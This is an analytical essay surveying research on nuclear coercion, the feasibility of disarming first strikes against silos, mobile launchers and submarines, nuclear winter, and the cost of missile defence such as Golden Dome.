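*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) compared about 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 by states with and without nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons had a poor record of making threats succeed. The paper argues that a threat works best when the challenger could simply seize what it is demanding, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they are no use for occupying territory and using them would bring worldwide condemnation.

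The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the pair's later book, gives the main figures from a set of 210 threats:

| Who made the threat | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 20% |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Nuclear-armed states facing a target without nuclear weapons | 16% |

The 20% success rate represents only ten successes, too few to support fine distinctions. The statistical tests found no significant advantage from a nuclear monopoly, but that does not show that nuclear weapons made these threats less effective.

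Kroenig's study of nuclear crises, published in the same journal issue, seemed to support the opposite conclusion. The better-armed side succeeded in about 54% of cases and its opponent in about 15%.

The two studies measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted explicit demands, most of them by or against states with no nuclear weapons. Kroenig counted crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and a state could win by holding on to what it already had. If a country refuses a demand and suffers nothing for it, Kroenig counts a win for that country, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count a failed threat. A large arsenal could therefore help a country resist pressure without helping it put pressure on others.

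### Missing cases

A deeper reason for the disagreement is that states choose which disputes to enter and how much to demand. Suppose strong states demand whole provinces, weak states demand only fishing rights, and both get what they want a third of the time. Their success rates are the same, but the strong states gain far more.

The data also omit disputes that never became crises because one side gave way early. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) find that the better-armed side tends to win crises when the two arsenals are similar in size, but has no advantage when they are very unequal. They argue that the missing disputes explain this pattern. A state with a vastly smaller arsenal risks annihilation, so it will normally concede before a crisis begins, unless conceding would itself threaten its survival. The very unequal crises that do occur are therefore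 mostly ones in which the weaker side will run almost any risk.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, instead divide threats by whether the target could have avoided the crisis. States that enter an avoidable crisis tend to be well matched in commitment and strength, so nobody can predict the winner from the size of the arsenals. When a threat takes the target by surprise, a large advantage in nuclear strength should help, because neither side had taken it into account when the dispute began. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

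Selection also affects which states have nuclear weapons. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, reviewers of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book pointed out that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are the most likely to build nuclear arsenals. Such states may make harder demands of more stubborn enemies, which would lower their success rate regardless of the weapons' effect. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley added that some results may depend on which state the researchers label the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis, the challenger could be the Soviet Union, for placing missiles in Cuba, or the United States, for demanding their removal.

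If superiority worked mainly by preventing disputes, well-armed states should face fewer of them. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tested this among nuclear-armed opponents and found that a larger arsenal did not make the other side less likely to start a crisis. This counts against the idea that nuclear powers often make silent concessions to each other. The study does not cover states without nuclear weapons, which have more reason to give way.

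A low success rate for threats is less reassuring when the country making them is a dominant power. The further ahead a country is, the more its rivals may concede without being threatened, and a list of threats would not include those concessions. A lead that appeared suddenly, before rivals had adjusted their policies, would also create the surprise disputes in which Downes and Glaser expect strength to matter most.

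### Small arsenals and none

Several states with no nuclear weapons have fought states that had them. China sent its army against American forces in Korea in 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Ukraine has fought Russia since 2022, and in 2024 it occupied part of Russia's Kursk region. None of the nuclear-armed states used their nuclear weapons in these wars, and none was fighting for its survival. Egypt, for example, wanted to recover the Sinai, and its army did not try to reach Israel's cities. The weaker states had good reason to think that a nuclear reply to a limited attack was unlikely. But restraint in a limited war is weak evidence of what a dominant power would do if it wanted to remove a rival for good.

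Weaker states seem to have deterred stronger ones better with a few nuclear weapons than with none. At the time of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had almost eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and only a small part of the Soviet arsenal could reach American soil. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, use the secret recordings of President Kennedy's meetings to show that he took little comfort from this advantage. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway," he told his advisers on 16 October 1962. Afterwards he told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone, which he believed numbered about two dozen, would have been a substantial deterrent to him.

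Preble and Ruiz also stress that the Soviet withdrawal was partly a trade. Kennedy's brother Robert made the Soviet ambassador a private offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. The president's national security adviser had argued that removing them would destroy the allies' confidence. The administration kept the deal secret, and for years Kennedy looked as if he had won by standing firm. Preble and Ruiz conclude that researchers should not treat such events as data points at all, since "winning" may mean little to the people involved.

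Their evidence is strong on what restrained Kennedy but weaker on what moved the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who may have settled for less because he knew how much smaller his arsenal was. Kennedy's words support the view that a small arsenal can deter an attack, though a large one may still help in bargaining.

The 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union supports the same conclusion. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had perhaps a few dozen weapons, while the Soviet Union had more than 10,000. After Soviet officials hinted at a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, China agreed to talks that it had been refusing. But China did not give up its territorial claims, and the Soviet Union did not carry out the strike.

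North Korea is the most extreme case. It first tested a nuclear device in 2006 and probably has around 50 warheads, about a hundredth of the American total. Since then the United States has helped to overthrow the government of Libya, which had given up its nuclear programme, and has bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. It has not attacked North Korea. But the United States also held back in 1994, when the Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean reactor. North Korea had no usable bomb then, but it had a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul. China's interest in its neighbour has been another reason for caution, so it is hard to say how much of North Korea's safety comes from its warheads.

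### Coalitions against a rising power

Weaker states can also join forces, as European states did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Many scholars have taken these examples to show that international systems tend towards a balance of power. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues checked this idea against eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, including the ancient Near East, Rome, India and China. They found no general tendency towards balance. One state dominated its system about as often as not.

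The state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another and unified China in 221 BC. The rivals formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate peace offers, and each member had an incentive to let the others do the fighting. Rival states also tended to be slow to copy the military and administrative reforms that had made the leading power strong. Coalitions sometimes succeeded, as when the Babylonians and Medes destroyed the Assyrian capital in 612 BC, but by then Assyria had dominated the Near East for more than a century.

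Wohlforth and his colleagues give more weight to two other obstacles. Conquerors often found it hard to govern and tax distant territory, so new land added little to their strength. As they expanded, they also met new powers from outside the old system. Neither obstacle would necessarily stop a modern dominant power. No powers remain outside today's international system, and better surveillance and automated administration could make conquered territory much easier to hold. But a modern dominant power might face states that could destroy its cities even as they were being defeated, which none of Qin's victims could do.

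## Could a leading power destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they are used?

The most direct way to escape retaliation is to destroy the other side's weapons before it can fire them. Such an attack would have to be almost perfect, because a single surviving missile submarine could destroy dozens of cities.

### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose the victim has n weapons and the attacker has a chance q of destroying each one. If the weapons' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is q^n, which shrinks quickly as the arsenal grows:

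| Chance of destroying each weapon (q) | 10 weapons | 100 weapons | 300 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

To have a 95% chance of destroying all 300 weapons, the attacker would need q, the chance of destroying each one, to be about 99.98%, or one failure in nearly 6,000. No missile is that reliable, so the attacker would have to send several at each target.

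A few surviving weapons might be enough to deter an attack, even though they could not do as much damage as 300. Tom Sauer (*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, 2007) argued that a country needs only one accurate and invulnerable weapon, because he could hardly imagine an American interest worth the certain loss of a major city. His argument is convincing for the disputes he had in mind. But a government that expected to gain permanent control of the world might accept the loss of a city, and the number of surviving weapons would then matter more.

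Real arsenals have shared weaknesses, so whether one weapon survives is not independent of whether the others do. A country's submarines may all use the same codes, and its mobile launchers may all be hiding from the same satellites. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker has secretly broken a code or built a sensor that exposes every weapon at once. The chance that nothing survives is then at least 10%, however many weapons the victim builds. With 3,000 fully independent weapons and a q of 99%, that chance would be less than one in a trillion.

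A weakness shared by many weapons can make an attack much more tempting without changing the average number that survive. Suppose two attackers each face 300 weapons. The first has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The second has a plan that destroys them all unless the victim has learned of it, in which case a tenth of the weapons survive. If there is a 10% chance that the victim has learned of the plan, an average of three weapons survive either attack. But the first attacker has only about a 5% chance of destroying all 300, compared with 90% for the second.

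Defenders therefore gain more from several kinds of weapon with different weaknesses than from many copies of one kind. The United States, Russia and China all have nuclear missiles in silos and on submarines, as well as nuclear-armed bombers. Russia and China also have missile launchers on trucks.

### A simulated attack on Russia

In *The End of MAD?*, the best-known modern calculation of a disarming strike, Lieber and Press (2006) simulated a surprise American attack on Russia. They used the same kind of model that Cold War analysts had used to show that neither superpower could disarm the other. They assumed that Russian forces were on peacetime alert, with mobile launchers in their garrisons and bombers on their airfields.

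Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* summarises an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces that Lieber and Press modelled. They counted 799 targets, including silos, garrisons, airfields and warhead stores, and calculated that the attack would need 2,890 warheads, with more for silos than for softer targets. The first weapons would come from submarines and aircraft that could strike with little warning, and land-based missiles would follow minutes later. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range weapon. Lieber and Press wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that this was still true if American weapons were 20% less accurate than they had assumed, or only 70% reliable.

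In 2006, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press concluded that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm Russia or China with a first strike. They accepted that an attack on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail.

Specialists on Russian forces disputed the assumptions behind the argument. In *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, a letter to *Foreign Affairs*, Podvig (2006) wrote that the argument looked convincing at first but that its assumptions about the condition of Russia's arsenal were questionable. *A Dangerous Game* reports a widespread Russian view that the article was illogical and irresponsible, and says that other technical experts, including Victor Esin and Vladimir Dvorkin, thought it underestimated Russia. Blair and Chen (2006) called nuclear primacy a fallacy, in what the physicist Frank von Hippel considered perhaps the most thorough reply.

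Pimpale thinks that AI could make a disarming strike feasible, but also sees practical problems with the 2006 plan. The United States normally had eight or nine missile submarines at sea and would have needed more, so some would have had to stay out late while others left on schedule. It would also have had to prepare about three-quarters of its bombers without Russian satellites detecting it. The Navy and Air Force would have had to coordinate all this for months, and one leak could have put Russia on alert.

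The simulation is also set at a time when America's rivals were unusually weak. In the early 2000s, Russian missile submarines made only about two patrols a year, down from about 60 in 1990. Sauer used an estimate that China had about 30 warheads that could reach another continent. At a q of 99%, an attacker would have had a 74% chance of destroying 30 independent weapons. Von Hippel, in his *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017), noted that Russia had since put more of its submarines to sea and more of its mobile missiles into the field. China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to Pentagon estimates that Pimpale cites. The United States deployed about 1,700 long-range warheads in 2025, fewer than the 2,890 in the simulated attack.

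In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy, better sensors and smaller arsenals have made disarming strikes more feasible almost everywhere, and they described Russia as the hardest test of this claim. The claim needs checking separately for each kind of target.

### Silos

A silo is a concrete shaft strong enough to protect a missile from anything but a very close nuclear explosion. Its location is known, so its safety depends on the attacker's weapons being inaccurate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by Lieber and Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

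If each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads in 1985 for a 99% chance of destroying one silo, and would now need two. Firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would leave two silos intact on average. Firing three at each would give the attacker an 82% chance of destroying all 200.

Aiming several warheads at one silo used to be difficult because the explosion of one could destroy or deflect the next, an effect planners call fratricide. According to *Article Review 88* (Ludvik 2017), Lieber and Press think that accuracy has removed this problem. They expect some warheads to fail in flight, but those that arrive will not miss. An attacker can therefore send a second warhead in case the first fails to arrive. If the first does arrive, it will destroy the silo, and the second will not be needed.

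Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald (2018), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted the technical point but thought it mattered little strategically, because only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos, and both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Lieber and Press answered that other countries use hardened shelters for aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts, which an attacker would also want to destroy.

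Silos can still protect missiles if there are enough of them. China has built about 320 new ones since Carr and MacDonald wrote. An attacker that did not know which silos held missiles would have to hit them all. At two warheads per silo, that would take about 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States deployed in 2025. An empty silo costs much less than the two warheads needed to destroy it. The other main way to protect missiles in silos is to launch them before the attacker's warheads arrive.

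### Mobile launchers

A missile on a truck is much easier to destroy than one in a silo, but the attacker has to find it first. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces flew many missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Lieber and Press argue that the hunt has since become much easier. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, drones and ground sensors can watch for long periods, and commanders receive the data much sooner.

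An attacker has to strike quickly because the area where a mobile launcher might be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. A launcher moving at 60 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres after ten minutes, and about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, although roads and terrain would rule out much of that area. The attacking missile's flight time adds to the delay, so even a perfect satellite picture is out of date when the warhead arrives.

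Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated how much of the network an opponent could watch with modern sensors. Their article, *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), presents the results as evidence that North Korea's mobile missiles are vulnerable. But Ludvik points out that a footnote in the article warns against applying the results directly to much larger countries. China's area is about 80 times North Korea's, and Russia's is about 140 times.

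Carr and MacDonald mainly objected that the article listed improvements in finding weapons without comparing them with improvements in hiding them. Defenders can jam sensors and attack satellites, and Pimpale expects that they could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but thought that they favour rich countries. Launcher crews once had to avoid only a few satellites, but now they must time their movements around many, look for hidden ground sensors, and guess what else might be watching. Both sides accept that a large, wealthy state might be able to protect its launchers, but neither gives much reason to think that a small, poor one could.

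Mobility protects a launcher only when it leaves its garage. Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so Pimpale considers a strike without warning the most feasible kind. Even if the victim had already sent its launchers into the countryside, Pimpale thinks that satellites and automated image analysis could still find most of them. This is a judgement about what an AI-assisted programme might achieve, and finding most of 100 launchers would still leave some to retaliate. A country can reduce its exposure by always keeping part of its force on the move, but this causes more accidents and more wear on the vehicles.

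### Submarines

Missile submarines are the main reason most analysts think a disarming strike on a major nuclear power would fail. In the same exchange of letters, the physicist Alvin Saperstein argued that Lieber and Press had not shown any significant threat to the submarines, and that the laws of physics would prevent better sensors from stopping devastating retaliation from the deep ocean. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas made the narrower objection that the 2017 article offered no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable.

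Lieber and Press had replied to Saperstein that, at times during the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. New American submarines will have to escape detection by whatever sensors exist over the next 30 to 40 years, and Russia and China face a harder problem because the United States leads in undersea warfare. The Cold War record shows that submarines are not inherently safe, but it is much weaker evidence about today's American boats, which are far quieter than the Soviet ones were. Ludvik adds that secrecy prevented Lieber and Press from using current data, so they could only show how vulnerable submarines were in the past.

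*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) is the most detailed open account of what it would take to destroy a rival's nuclear-armed submarines. An attacker has to search for each submarine, detect it, identify it and follow it until the strike, and the defender can interfere at every stage.

The ocean is very large compared with the range of most sensors. Suppose a searcher moves at 18 km/h and detects any submarine within 5 km on either side (invented figures). It covers about 180 square kilometres an hour, so it would need about 25 years to sweep the roughly 40 million square kilometres in which American submarines might hide. Even a full sweep could miss a submarine, because it may move into an area that the searcher has already checked. If the search is random, the chance of having found the submarine after time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time for a single sweep. That chance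 is 63% after 25 years and reaches 95% after about 75. A hundred such searchers would need about nine months to reach 95%, but a patrol usually lasts only two or three. Ten thousand would need less than three days, so a sharp fall in the cost of underwater drones would matter a great deal.

More sensors also produce more false alarms. A search system may have to decide millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour and one false alarm in every 100,000, it would raise 240 false alarms a day while looking for eight or nine submarines. Operators can make the system less sensitive, but then it will miss the quietest submarines. Better computing eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it, because sound changes unpredictably as it travels through water and some information never reaches the sensor.

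Submarines have become so quiet that they sometimes collide. HMS *Vanguard* and the French submarine *Le Triomphant*, both carrying nuclear missiles, hit each other in the Atlantic in 2009. Navies now rely more on active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to move off. Stefanick thinks a tracking device secretly attached to a submarine's hull would be very unlikely to work, because the defender controls the port and can inspect the hull, and any signal strong enough for the attacker to pick up would also reveal the device to the defender.

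Russia and China cannot rely on the open ocean as much. Their submarines have been noisier, and their ports are close to American allies. They therefore keep their submarines in "bastions", nearby seas such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where mines, aircraft, surface ships and attack submarines can threaten intruders. Defending these areas ties up forces that they could use elsewhere, but the United States must risk scarce attack submarines to hunt there. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the United States to be highly certain of finding them at the start of a crisis.

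Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. Eli Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He finds that, of these, only AI can improve detection, by processing the sounds picked up by passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses. He expects gradual improvement, and thinks a real threat to the submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

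China is working on an undersea surveillance programme called Transparent Oceans. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) described this programme and uncrewed vehicles as the two main parts of China's undersea modernisation. But he stressed that public information is limited and that his conclusions are tentative. The same secrecy limits the work of Sanchez and Stefanick, since a navy that could track its rival's submarines would have good reason to hide that ability.

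Pimpale is more optimistic about the attacker's chances. In peacetime most missile submarines are in port, where satellites can see them, so the attacker has only "a handful" to find at sea. Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make the necessary sensors cheap enough to deploy in large numbers. The search would not have to be perfect, in Pimpale's view, because missile defences might stop any missiles that survive. But Pimpale describes the analysis as qualitative, since much of the information needed for a full calculation is classified. Stefanick and Sanchez offer the stronger evidence on what known sensors can do.

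Their forecasts may still be poor guides to a world with one dominant power. Stefanick has two main reasons for confidence. The first is that the United States, China and Russia will probably improve their undersea technology in parallel, so each can use new sensors to guard its own submarines before a rival can use them to hunt. That would not hold if one power were far ahead of the others. The second is that a quiet submarine is hard to pick out of a noisy sea, which does not depend on who is ahead.

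Having more submarines at sea also makes it harder to follow them all at once. If an attacker could follow each of eight submarines half the time, and its success with one did not affect its success with the others, it would be following all eight on about one day in 256. It could in principle wait for such a day, but it would have to know that it had found every submarine and keep the rest of its forces ready to strike for months. Britain and France each aim to have at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. When only one is at sea, the same attacker would be following it half the time.

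### Command networks and launch on warning

An attacker that cannot destroy all the weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. It could attack warning satellites and radio stations, use malicious software, or kill the leaders who can give the order. Pimpale judges that submarine communications are vulnerable everywhere, but that a defender could protect its links to silos cheaply by burying many separate cables.

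In most cases, attacking a rival's leaders and command networks would only delay retaliation. Soviet designers built Perimeter to pass on launch authority if the leadership died, and British submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's instructions in case Britain is destroyed. Pimpale guesses that killing a country's leaders would delay its response by about ten minutes. That could be long enough to destroy missiles in silos, but it would make little difference to a submarine that can wait for days. An attack on command networks therefore works best alongside an attack on weapons in known locations, and does little against hidden ones.

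Launch on warning is the policy of firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it arrives. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine off Norway could reach Moscow in about ten. In that time, sensors have to detect the launch, officers have to pass on the warning, a leader has to decide, and crews have to receive the order and fire. If any step takes too long, the attack arrives first. Lieber and Press thought that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond, by which time most of their forces would be destroyed.

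An attacker cannot count on its victim to wait until warheads land before retaliating. The United States has kept open the option of launching earlier but has not depended on it, and a White House official said in 1997 that the country would confirm explosions before retaliating. Russia announced in 2024 that it might use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information that a massive air or missile attack was crossing its border. A Chinese military text also allows for a launch before enemy warheads arrive. Even a small chance of an early launch can deter an attacker with very accurate weapons, because a chance of retaliation of about one in twenty may be enough.

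This protection raises the risk of accidental war. In 1995 a Russian warning system misidentified a scientific rocket launched off Norway as a missile from an American submarine. Von Hippel argues that the pursuit of counterforce makes such mistakes more dangerous, because a government that fears a disarming strike has more reason to fire quickly and to believe a false alarm. When he wrote, China had no early-warning system and could not launch on warning. It has since deployed radars and what are probably warning satellites. Press (2019) argues in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that states may take risky steps to protect their arsenals during a crisis if they think their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks are vulnerable. A leading power that improves its ability to disarm a rival can therefore increase its own risk of being hit, even if it never intends to attack.

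### Would an unanswered attack be safe?

Even if the strike succeeds completely and nobody fires back, the attacker could still suffer from the radioactive fallout and climate changes caused by its own weapons.

Fallout is worst when a weapon explodes at or near the ground. The fireball sucks up soil, radioactive material sticks to it, and the heavier particles fall back within hours or days, mostly downwind. A traditional attack on silos would use many such explosions. Von Hippel wrote that an American first strike on Russia or China would inevitably kill millions. Most of the deaths would be in the target country and its neighbours, which may include the attacker's allies. Only a small part of the radiation would reach a distant attacker, so fallout is a much stronger limit on an attack across a land border than across an ocean.

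"Nuclear winter" is the theory that burning cities would send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight around the world. Rain quickly washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but there is little rain above about 12 km. Sunlight there heats the dark particles and lifts them higher, where they can stay for years.

The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues modelled several cases in 2007. In one, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of about the Hiroshima bomb's size over each other's cities. The fires put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and the Earth's average surface temperature falls by about 1.25 °C. In another, the United States and Russia use most of their arsenals, which produces 150 million tonnes of soot. The temperature falls by 7 to 8 °C, more than the difference between the last ice age and the centuries before industrialisation. Lili Xia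 and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war on the larger scale.

In 2012 Robock and Owen Toon argued that a country that used its arsenal in a first strike would destroy itself even if its victim never retaliated, an outcome they called "self-assured destruction".

The main dispute is about how much soot would rise high enough to have a large effect on the climate. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires in the India–Pakistan case in more detail. They found that the fires would produce about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority would stay below 12 km and soon wash out, with much smaller effects on the climate. When they put 5 million tonnes directly into the upper atmosphere, their climate model gave results similar to Robock's, so the two groups disagree mainly about the fires.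 Robock and Toon objected that the area Reisner's team simulated had too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city. In 2020, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led by Benjamin Wagman found that the outcome depends heavily on the amount of fuel per square metre.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies study ordered by Congress, reviewed the evidence and found large uncertainties at almost every step, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise. It did not settle the dispute, and it called for more coordinated comparisons between models. The United Nations General Assembly set up a separate scientific panel in 2024, which is due to report in 2027.

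A disarming strike would probably produce much less soot than the 150-million-tonne case, which assumes attacks on cities and industry. Most silos are in farmland or steppe, where there is far less to burn. But air bases, submarine ports and command posts are often close to towns. If strikes on just 100 of the 799 targets in Lieber and Press's simulation set fire to dense urban areas, as many areas would burn as in the India–Pakistan case, and the warheads would be several times more powerful. The attacker might then face failed harvests, though probably not its own destruction.

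Nuclear winter can restrain an attacker only if its leaders believe in it, and planners who leave fires out of their calculations will also leave out the smoke that would cause it. The sociologist Lynn Eden showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American war planners left out fire damage for decades. She traced the omission to routines that grew out of precision bombing and concentrated on blast, and rejected the usual explanation that fire was inherently harder to predict.

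Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons could remove most of the self-inflicted harm. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a hardened target grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so an attacker that halves its average miss distance can use a weapon one-eighth as powerful. A smaller weapon can also destroy a silo while exploding high enough to avoid sucking up soil, so it would leave virtually no local fallout. Pimpale estimates that such methods might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Smaller explosions would also start fewer and smaller fires. Ludvik thinks this makes a first strike more attractive, especially in a crisis.

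Conventional weapons would produce no fallout, but Lieber and Press doubt that such weapons alone could destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces. The most powerful American conventional bomb has the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest American nuclear weapon has the force of about 300 tons. Against a hardened target, a conventional bomb has to score a direct hit, which jamming or bad weather can prevent.

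The same reasoning limits the case for small nuclear weapons, which suit silos because silos do not move. To destroy a mobile launcher whose position is uncertain by several kilometres, an attacker would need a large explosion or many small ones. A command bunker deep inside a mountain might require a powerful weapon that explodes at or below the surface, the worst case for fallout. The United States also does not yet have enough low-yield warheads on its long-range missiles for a clean strike on a large arsenal.

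## Could missile defence cancel the threat of retaliation?

A leading power that could not destroy all of a rival's missiles on the ground might try to shoot down the rest in flight. The United States has spent more than $400 billion on defences against ballistic missiles since 1957. In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society panel of physicists and engineers found that none of the resulting systems had proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

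### Three chances to intercept

A missile would take about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. A defence can try to stop it in any of three phases.

The boost phase, when the missile's engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes. The missile is bright and easy to track, and it still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit can destroy them all. But an interceptor fired from land, sea or air usually has to start within about 500 km of the point where it would hit the missile, and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. Interceptors fired from ships or drones off North Korea's coast would have to chase the missile as it flew inland over China. The panel calculated that even an interceptor travelling at 5 km per second, fired with no pause for a human decision, could not catch a solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 launched from the north-centre of the country in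 time to protect Boston. Interceptors in orbit avoid this problem of geography, but each one passes over any given launch site only briefly.

In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defence time for several interception attempts, but there is no air to slow light objects, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. It can also blind the defence by exploding a warhead early. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a region of charged gas more than 400 km across, which many radars could not penetrate.

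The only system that now protects the continental United States against intercontinental missiles works in this phase. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and its operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. In scripted tests, the system's interceptors hit their targets 11 times out of 20. If each interceptor had an independent 55% chance of success, four would stop a warhead 96% of the time, and 40 would have a 66% chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack. But a design flaw common to all the interceptors would make extra shots useless. If ten missiles each released one warhead and two convincing decoys, the system would face 30 objects and, firing four interceptors at each, could engage only 11.

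The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, less than a minute before it reaches its target. Air strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors must be very close to what they protect, so each battery can defend a city or a military base but not a country.

### Stopping one missile, or ten

The panel asked what it would take to defend the United States against a single North Korean missile, and against ten launched less than a minute apart. For interceptors in orbit, it calculated the number needed to keep at least one within reach of each missile at all times:

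| Attack | Interceptors fired almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuelled missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuelled missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid fuel makes such a difference because it burns faster. An interceptor would have about 220 seconds to reach the liquid-fuelled missile but only about 120 to reach the solid-fuelled one. Allowing for the time the interceptor needs to accelerate, its range against the solid-fuelled missile is roughly half as long and the area it covers is roughly a quarter as large, so the defence needs about four times as many interceptors.

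These are minimum figures, because they assume that no interceptor fails and that Alaska and some northern cities go undefended. Better sensors and machine learning might save some seconds, but the panel knew of no estimate of how many. It concluded that American defences against even this small threat are weak and will probably remain so for 15 years. It did not study defence against Russia or China, which have far more missiles and better ways of getting past interceptors.

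### The price of one more missile

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missile attacks of every kind, a programme now called Golden Dome. Its design is largely secret, so the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) used a hypothetical system that would do roughly what the order required, and estimated that it would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

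Most of that would pay for interceptors in orbit. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the office assumed 7,800 interceptors at $22 million each. They would have to orbit so low that atmospheric drag would bring each one down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000. This layer would cost $743 billion and would be designed to engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously. If the defence fires twice at each missile, it needs 20 interceptors within reach, or one in every 390 in orbit.

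That comes to about $74 billion per missile. The American Physical Society's panel estimated that adding one more missile to an attack would cost about $20 million in 2021 dollars, based on the cost of the American Minuteman III. The defence would therefore have to spend about $3,700 for each dollar the other side spent, or roughly $3,000 after adjusting for inflation. A rival that spent $1 billion on 50 more missiles would force the leading power to spend $3.7 trillion.

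The missile price excludes the warhead, the launcher and 20 years of upkeep, but even if including them raised the price tenfold, the ratio would still be above 300. The panel's ratio, for slower-burning missiles, was about 1,000. Cheaper rockets would not lower the ratio much, because the budget office had already assumed very low launch prices, and launches made up less than 5% of the layer's cost. A much lower ratio would require far cheaper satellites, which some writers expect if AI transforms manufacturing.

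The ratio applies to missiles launched together from one region. Other interceptors move into range within about 200 seconds, so a constellation that can engage one missile at a time could engage ten if they came several minutes apart, but an attacker would normally launch them together. A poor country may also be limited more by its supply of warheads than by money. By some estimates, North Korea makes enough nuclear material for three to seven weapons a year, though it could also launch rockets without warheads to draw interceptors away.

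Ground-based interceptors look much cheaper. Existing ones cost about $70 million each, so firing four or five at a missile costs $280 million to $350 million, or 14 to 18 times the cost of the missile. But if each missile released nine decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, that ratio would rise tenfold.

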